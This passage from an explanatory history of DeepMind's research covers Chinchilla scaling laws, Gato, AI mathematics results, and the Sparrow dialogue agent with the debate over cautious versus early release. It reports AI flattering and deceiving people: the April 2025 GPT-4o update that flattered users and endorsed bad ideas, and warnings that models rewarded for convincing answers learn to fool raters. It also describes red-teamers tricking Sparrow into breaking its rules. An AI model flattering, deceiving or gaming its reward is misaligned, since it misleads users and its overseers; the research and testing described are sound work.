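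Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models at DeepMind. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which size had the lowest loss at every level of compute. The best N grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and those that were too large saw too little data, so a graph of loss against size formed a valley. The lowest points gave C^0.49.
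- They fitted a formula to the final losses of all the models, which gave C^0.46.

All three results imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The formula also shows why:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word in a text is not always predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

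Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. With the compute budget C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. Loss is lowest when shifting a little compute from data to parameters would raise the penalty for limited data by as much as it lowers the penalty for limited model size.

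The team tested the result by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
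| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.03, but its additional training data lowered it by almost 0.09. The overall improvement raised the typical probability of the correct next token only from 13.7% to 14.4%, but it made a clear difference to what the model could do. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also takes about a quarter as much computation to run, since the computation needed to produce each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

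Chinchilla also benefited from a better version of the training algorithm and more precisely stored parameters, and in a test with a small model these changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two large runs that Hoffmann and colleagues could compare. A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence because both models used the same training set-up and about 10^21 operations each. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one with 4.7 billion, the size implied by Kaplan's law.

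### Why the 2020 law was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually so that the parameters settle. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter run. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that most of the earlier models were very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

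Later experiments supported the point about small models but largely ruled out the schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected it step by step. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, before an adjustment that had brought it down to 0.73. Their results on one of two datasets were:

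| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Counting the work done by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Also matching the schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings instead, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The schedule barely mattered, and the result in the last row agrees with Chinchilla even though the learning rate was never lowered. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a related cause. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers that the network can process. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a tiny model's. When Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, left out the embeddings and simulated small models, they got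 exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

### How well Chinchilla's result has held up

Chinchilla's analysis contained a mistake too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflated the data penalty by about 13%. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early. The published margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

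The correction strengthened the main conclusion. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which did not match the other two methods or the 20 that DeepMind used. The refitted formula gives about 20. It also predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. That gap is about half what the original formula predicted, so more of Chinchilla's lead may have come from its better training algorithm than the first analysis suggested.

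Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem with the Chinchilla paper, whose model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard calculation gives. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. But adding a constant to every model's size, or subtracting one, could change how the ratio varied with compute, and leaving out the embeddings distorts the sizes in much the same way.

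The formula is least reliable far from the balance it recommends. It assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on a model's size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit does depend on size, and added one exponent to link them. This cut the average error on the largest runs in the team's data from 5.2% to 0.7%, but made almost no difference on another team's data. At the scale of the largest current models, the two formulas' estimates of the best ratio differ by a factor of 100, so it is not safe to extrapolate the figure of 20 indefinitely.

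Developers now often deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's rule minimises loss for a given amount of training computation and ignores the computation needed to use the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token, against 6N to train on one, so once it has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, its use has taken as much computation as its training. A popular chatbot can pass that point quickly. Training a smaller model for longer then reduces total computation, even if a larger one would have reached the same quality with less training. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. According to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), quality keeps improving at such ratios, but less than Chinchilla's formula predicts.

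### Gato

Gato extended the method behind language models to actions. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned every kind of data into one stream of tokens that a transformer could process. They cut text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and numbered them from 0. Button presses in games were already whole numbers. Measurements such as the angle of a robot's joint vary continuously, so the team sorted them into 1,024 ranges, numbered from 32,000 upwards. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network converted each square into the same form as the other tokens. For each moment of a game, the stream contains what is on the screen, a separator and the button pressed, in that order. Gato learned to predict the text and the actions but not the images.

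Specialist agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning, had already mastered the tasks, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of their better attempts. The researchers usually began Gato's input with part of a successful demonstration to show it which task to do. Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, because a larger network would have been too slow to control a robot in real time.

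On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, Gato got at least half of the expert's score, on a scale where acting at random counts as zero. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. But a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so learning everything else had made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might close this gap. They had some evidence, since performance rose steadily across three sizes of Gato, but the largest was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

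The more important question for AGI is whether learning many tasks makes new ones easier to learn. To test this, the team held back four tasks and then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. Broad training helped with balancing a pole and with a robotic assembly task. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, training on similar mazes was enough. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training did best. On a real robot, the full Gato learned to stack a blue block on a green one with 60% success after 500 demonstrations and some simulated ones, while a network trained from scratch reached 0.5%. The benefit was large, but Gato had already seen thousands of examples of the same arm stacking red on blue. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) fairly concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework.

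Later researchers mostly kept Gato's aim but changed its starting point. Training such an agent from scratch takes a lot of computing, so they began to build on models that had already learned from text and images, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) notes. One such agent is GEA, from *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), which handles robots, games and computer screens. In a simulated task of picking up objects, it succeeded 83% of the time in places it had not seen before, and beat an agent trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's data. According to *OmniActor* (2025), GEA's developers found that imitation alone rarely taught it to recover from mistakes, and they added reinforcement learning. This suggests that Gato most lacked broad knowledge of the world from text and images, and then practice of its own.

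Some researchers now want agents to learn an explicit model of how their actions change the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that this may help agents plan and adapt to new tasks. Marcus had also called for models of the world, but he wanted people to build in more of the structure that these systems learn from data.

### Mathematics as a test of the three views

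Mathematics was among Gopher's weakest subjects, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. How they solved them is a good test of the argument about scale.

Dividing the same compute better between model size and data did not consistently improve results in mathematics. Chinchilla scored 31.9% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, up from Gopher's 23.7%, but 32% on college mathematics, down from 37%. In June 2022 Google researchers presented Minerva, a version of the language model PaLM trained further, in several sizes, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. On a set of competition problems, the original PaLM improved only from 1.5% to 8.8% as it grew from 8 billion parameters to 540 billion. Minerva scored 14.1% with 8 billion and 33.6% with 540 billion. Further training on suitable text therefore improved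 the 8-billion-parameter model's score more than a 67-fold increase in size did, but the largest model gained much more from that training.

Reinforcement learning then brought a bigger jump. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large language model by rewarding it for correct final answers. The model learned to write out much longer reasoning before answering, and its score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with no change in size. With the same method, a model about a twentieth the size, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 47%. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift of emphasis from what a model learns in training to what it works out when somebody uses it.

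Rae and colleagues were therefore right that scale alone was unlikely to be enough, at least if scale means larger models trained in the same way. De Freitas's slogan looks wrong by that definition, but his full list, which included better data and memory, has proved largely right. Silver and his colleagues were right that reward could produce abilities nobody had programmed. But DeepSeek's model had first been trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human writing, so its success doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough. Mathematics is also unusually suited to reinforcement learning because, as in a game, a computer can often check the result.

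Results in mathematics at first seemed to support Marcus's case for explicit symbols. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that relied on formal languages, in which a program can check every step. A year later its Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard by reasoning in ordinary English, so formal symbols were not essential at that level. Marcus's complaint about reliability is harder to settle with results in mathematics, because a mathematician can discard a hundred wrong proofs and keep the one that passes the check, while someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice usually can't test its answers that way.

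## Sparrow and the choice between caution and release

DeepMind had researchers working on false and harmful chatbot answers well before ChatGPT was released. Some came from AI ethics, which dealt mainly with harms to people today, such as discrimination, and others from AI safety, which dealt mainly with controlling far more capable systems in the future. In 2017 DeepMind hired the political philosopher Iason Gabriel and opened an ethics unit, which Legassick and Harding (2017) announced in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. DeepMind also had two safety teams. The Alignment team studied how an AI system might come to act knowingly against its designers' wishes, and the Scalable Alignment team looked for ways to supervise systems whose answers people find hard to judge. Filan (2022) interviewed Scalable Alignment's leader, Geoffrey Irving, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey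 Irving*.

In 2021, Gabriel and Irving worked with colleagues on two papers about the risks of language models. In the longer one, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, the effects of talking to a machine that seems human, and wider damage to jobs and the environment. They left out the benefits, so DeepMind could not use the list alone to decide whether releasing a model was worth the risk. They also expected to have missed some risks that would become clear only over time.

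Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) argued in *Alignment of Language Agents* that a system that can only write text can still do serious harm, for instance by deceiving or manipulating its users. This can happen by accident if designers reward something slightly different from what they want. For example, if people reward answers that sound right, a model may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong. Researchers had proposed ways to help people judge answers beyond their own competence, but had tried them only on toy problems.

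*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), described a partial remedy, a version of Gopher called GopherCite that was trained to back its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. Paid raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the model declined up to a third of the questions, those where its confidence was lowest. But a quotation can support a false answer. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited the advertising slogan.

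### How Sparrow worked

Sparrow, which DeepMind presented in September 2022, combined quotations of this kind with written rules of behaviour. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started from Chinchilla and put a prompt before each conversation showing a polite, well-informed assistant answering questions, so that Chinchilla continued the text in that role. This prompted version needed no further training and became the baseline for the tests.

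Suppose a user asks how many people are aboard the International Space Station. Prompted Chinchilla can draw only on its training data, so it may confidently give a number that is a year out of date. Sparrow can look up the answer by writing a search query. A program sends the query to Google and pastes a passage from the results into the conversation, and Sparrow then writes its reply. The user sees the reply together with the passage.

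The researchers wrote 23 rules in plain English to define good behaviour. Some prohibited threats, insults and stereotypes. Others restricted medical and legal advice, or barred Sparrow from pretending to be human.

Paid participants then gave two kinds of judgement. For the first, they read a conversation with several possible replies and picked the best. One reply about the space station might give the right number with a passage from a news page, another might give an old number without a source, and a third might describe the station's history but leave out the number. For the second, each participant received one rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and judged whether it had. A participant testing the rule about human identity might ask Sparrow what the view was like on its last visit to the station. Judging one named rule is easier than deciding whether a conversation was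 "bad" in general, and researchers can learn from the answer what to fix.

People cannot judge the millions of replies that reinforcement learning requires. The researchers therefore trained two reward models, networks that predict human judgements and use them to score another model's output. Both were further-trained versions of Chinchilla. The preference model gives each reply a number, r. If people must choose between replies A and B, the predicted probability that they choose A is:

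P(A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one network can handle all the rules.

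For each answer, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four with a search and four without, and used the reward models to pick the one with the best combined score for preference and rule-following. The preference model therefore also determined when Sparrow showed evidence. The space station question would probably get a current number with a good source, and "hello" a reply without one.

The reward models also supplied the score for reinforcement learning. Sparrow replied to many questions and conversations, some from people and some from language models prompted to be provocative, and training made its high-scoring replies more likely. Reinforcement learning worked best when combined with the choice among candidate replies. The score is only a prediction of what people would approve of, unlike the score in a game. The warning from Kenton and colleagues therefore applies here, because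 a reply that fools the participants also earns a high reward.

Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had developed the basic technique behind this method together in 2017, and by early 2022 OpenAI was using it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

### What the tests found

In the test on factual questions, participants judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. Sparrow's replies met both conditions 78% of the time. The share of replies that were true may have been different, because an unreliable web page can support a false answer. DeepMind chose this measure because even experts find it difficult to check whether an answer is correct.

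In the second test, which covered 18 of the rules, participants tried to make Sparrow break one and succeeded in 8% of conversations. Prompted Chinchilla broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Most users aren't trying to cause trouble, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But if a public chatbot had a million conversations a day and 1% were hostile, a rate of 8% would still mean 800 broken rules a day. Public users can also share the tricks that work, which study participants mostly can't.

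Sparrow did worst on social bias. A single story about a male doctor breaks no rule, but a model is biased if nearly all the doctors in its stories are men. The rules apply to one conversation at a time, so neither the participants nor the rule model could detect a pattern across thousands of them. Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns with standard sets of questions, including some where the text does not say which of two people did something and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Sparrow tended to rely on stereotypes, and although the training improved its scores on the rules, it made Sparrow more biased than the baseline on some measures.

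Irving contrasted this work with AlphaFold, where an experiment can show whether the program got the shape right. With conversation, he told VentureBeat for *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, "there will be no full definition of success". Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist interviewed for the same article, objected that people differ about what is offensive and that fixed rules miss unusual cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) raised a related concern in *In conversation with AI*, arguing that good conversation follows different norms in different settings, so a false statement that would be a fault in a scientific discussion may be proper in a story. Irving agreed that DeepMind's researchers could not decide the rules alone and wanted to involve outside experts and the public, but no process for doing so existed when DeepMind presented Sparrow.

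### The arguments for waiting and for release

Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not released Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Hassabis made a broader case for caution in a TIME interview published in January 2023. He said he would "advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise that their material is dangerous. Perrigo, the interviewer, later wrote in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) that they had spoken a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so Hassabis was not reacting to its success.

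One argument for waiting is that a company can't take back the effects of a release. A chatbot's dangerous advice can harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Developers should therefore study a system scientifically before they release it, as Hassabis argued in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). A release also pressures competitors to follow, so one company's haste can leave every laboratory with less time for tests.

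OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from similar worries. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, saying it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. Altman argued the following February that releasing gradually more powerful systems gives people, governments and institutions time to understand them and adapt. A laboratory that kept its work secret until it was very powerful would, he argued, confront the world with one sudden change. On this view, it is much better to make mistakes while the systems are weak.

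OpenAI also had some evidence that laboratories are poor at guessing what will go wrong. It had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and in March 2022 it reported that people had tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes than the disinformation campaigns it had worried about. Spam for dubious medical products was one example. Weidinger and colleagues had conceded much the same point when they wrote that their list was probably incomplete. But learning from public use only works if the developer monitors that use and can respond, and if the mistakes are small enough to correct.

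A less flattering explanation is that DeepMind was late rather than careful. Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind engineer, said in August 2026 that his team had built a system very like ChatGPT, called LMChat, a year before OpenAI did. *赛博义父Tibo爆料* (Jay, 2026) reports his recollection that Google was too nervous to release it and that DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that might disrupt Google's business. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at those results.

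Sottiaux now works for OpenAI and was recalling events from years earlier, so his account needs some caution. But Jeff Dean, the former head of Google Brain, has also said that Google had an internal chatbot before ChatGPT. He gave different reasons for holding it back. It didn't always get things right by the standards of search, and it had some safety issues, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a company can worry about accuracy and revenue at once. If both are right, Google and DeepMind had kept up in the technology but were late to see how many people would happily use a chatbot that was often wrong.

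### Whether the delay bought safety

ChatGPT spread within weeks, and critics soon found that it made up facts and could produce racist text. TIME reported that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow sometime in 2023, and was taking longer so that it could work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. This reason is slightly odd, because Sparrow already cited sources, though perhaps not reliably enough for a product. By early February, Hassabis had told a Swiss newspaper that DeepMind was working to compete with ChatGPT (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*).

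Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, that same day. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost more than $100 billion in market value, a figure that Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026) also gives. Bard ran on LaMDA, a separate Google language model. DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, even after merging with Google Brain in April.

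The speed of this change is the best evidence for the commercial explanation. The competition had changed between September and February, but Sparrow's biases had not gone away, and nobody had announced a way to remove them. Irving's reasons could still have been sincere, because the researchers who worried about bias were not the executives who decided when Google needed a chatbot. Hassabis has also been consistent about what he would have preferred. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he said he would rather AI had stayed at "more of a scientific level".

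DeepMind's caution was also uneven. It did not release its chatbot, but it published the Chinchilla results, which showed competitors how to get a better model from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing them would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use them. DeepMind went ahead partly because others already knew about the effect. That argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to chatbots, which several companies knew how to build by 2022.

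The delay therefore did very little for the public. People who wanted a chatbot used OpenAI's, and Google hurried to respond with a different system. Waiting might have achieved more if the other laboratories had waited too, but DeepMind could not make them. DeepMind did produce useful research in that time, and current assistants use methods closely related to most of Sparrow's. Training on human preferences through a reward model became standard with ChatGPT. Assistants now routinely search the web and link to their sources. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models against written principles, but a language model makes many of the judgements that DeepMind asked people to make, so the rules can be longer and more detailed. Sparrow was not necessarily the source of all these practices. OpenAI's WebGPT was already searching the web and citing pages in 2021, as Menick and colleagues acknowledged.

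A later failure at OpenAI tests the argument for release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI partly blamed an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The public had quickly found a fault that OpenAI's own tests had missed, as supporters of release would expect. But the danger of rewarding approval instead of good advice was already known, since Kenton and colleagues had warned about badly chosen rewards four years earlier, and a test for flattery could have caught the fault before hundreds of millions of people had access. Waiting is most useful for faults like this one, which researchers have already described and can test for. Sparrow's social bias was another, but DeepMind never published a later version of Sparrow that corrected it.
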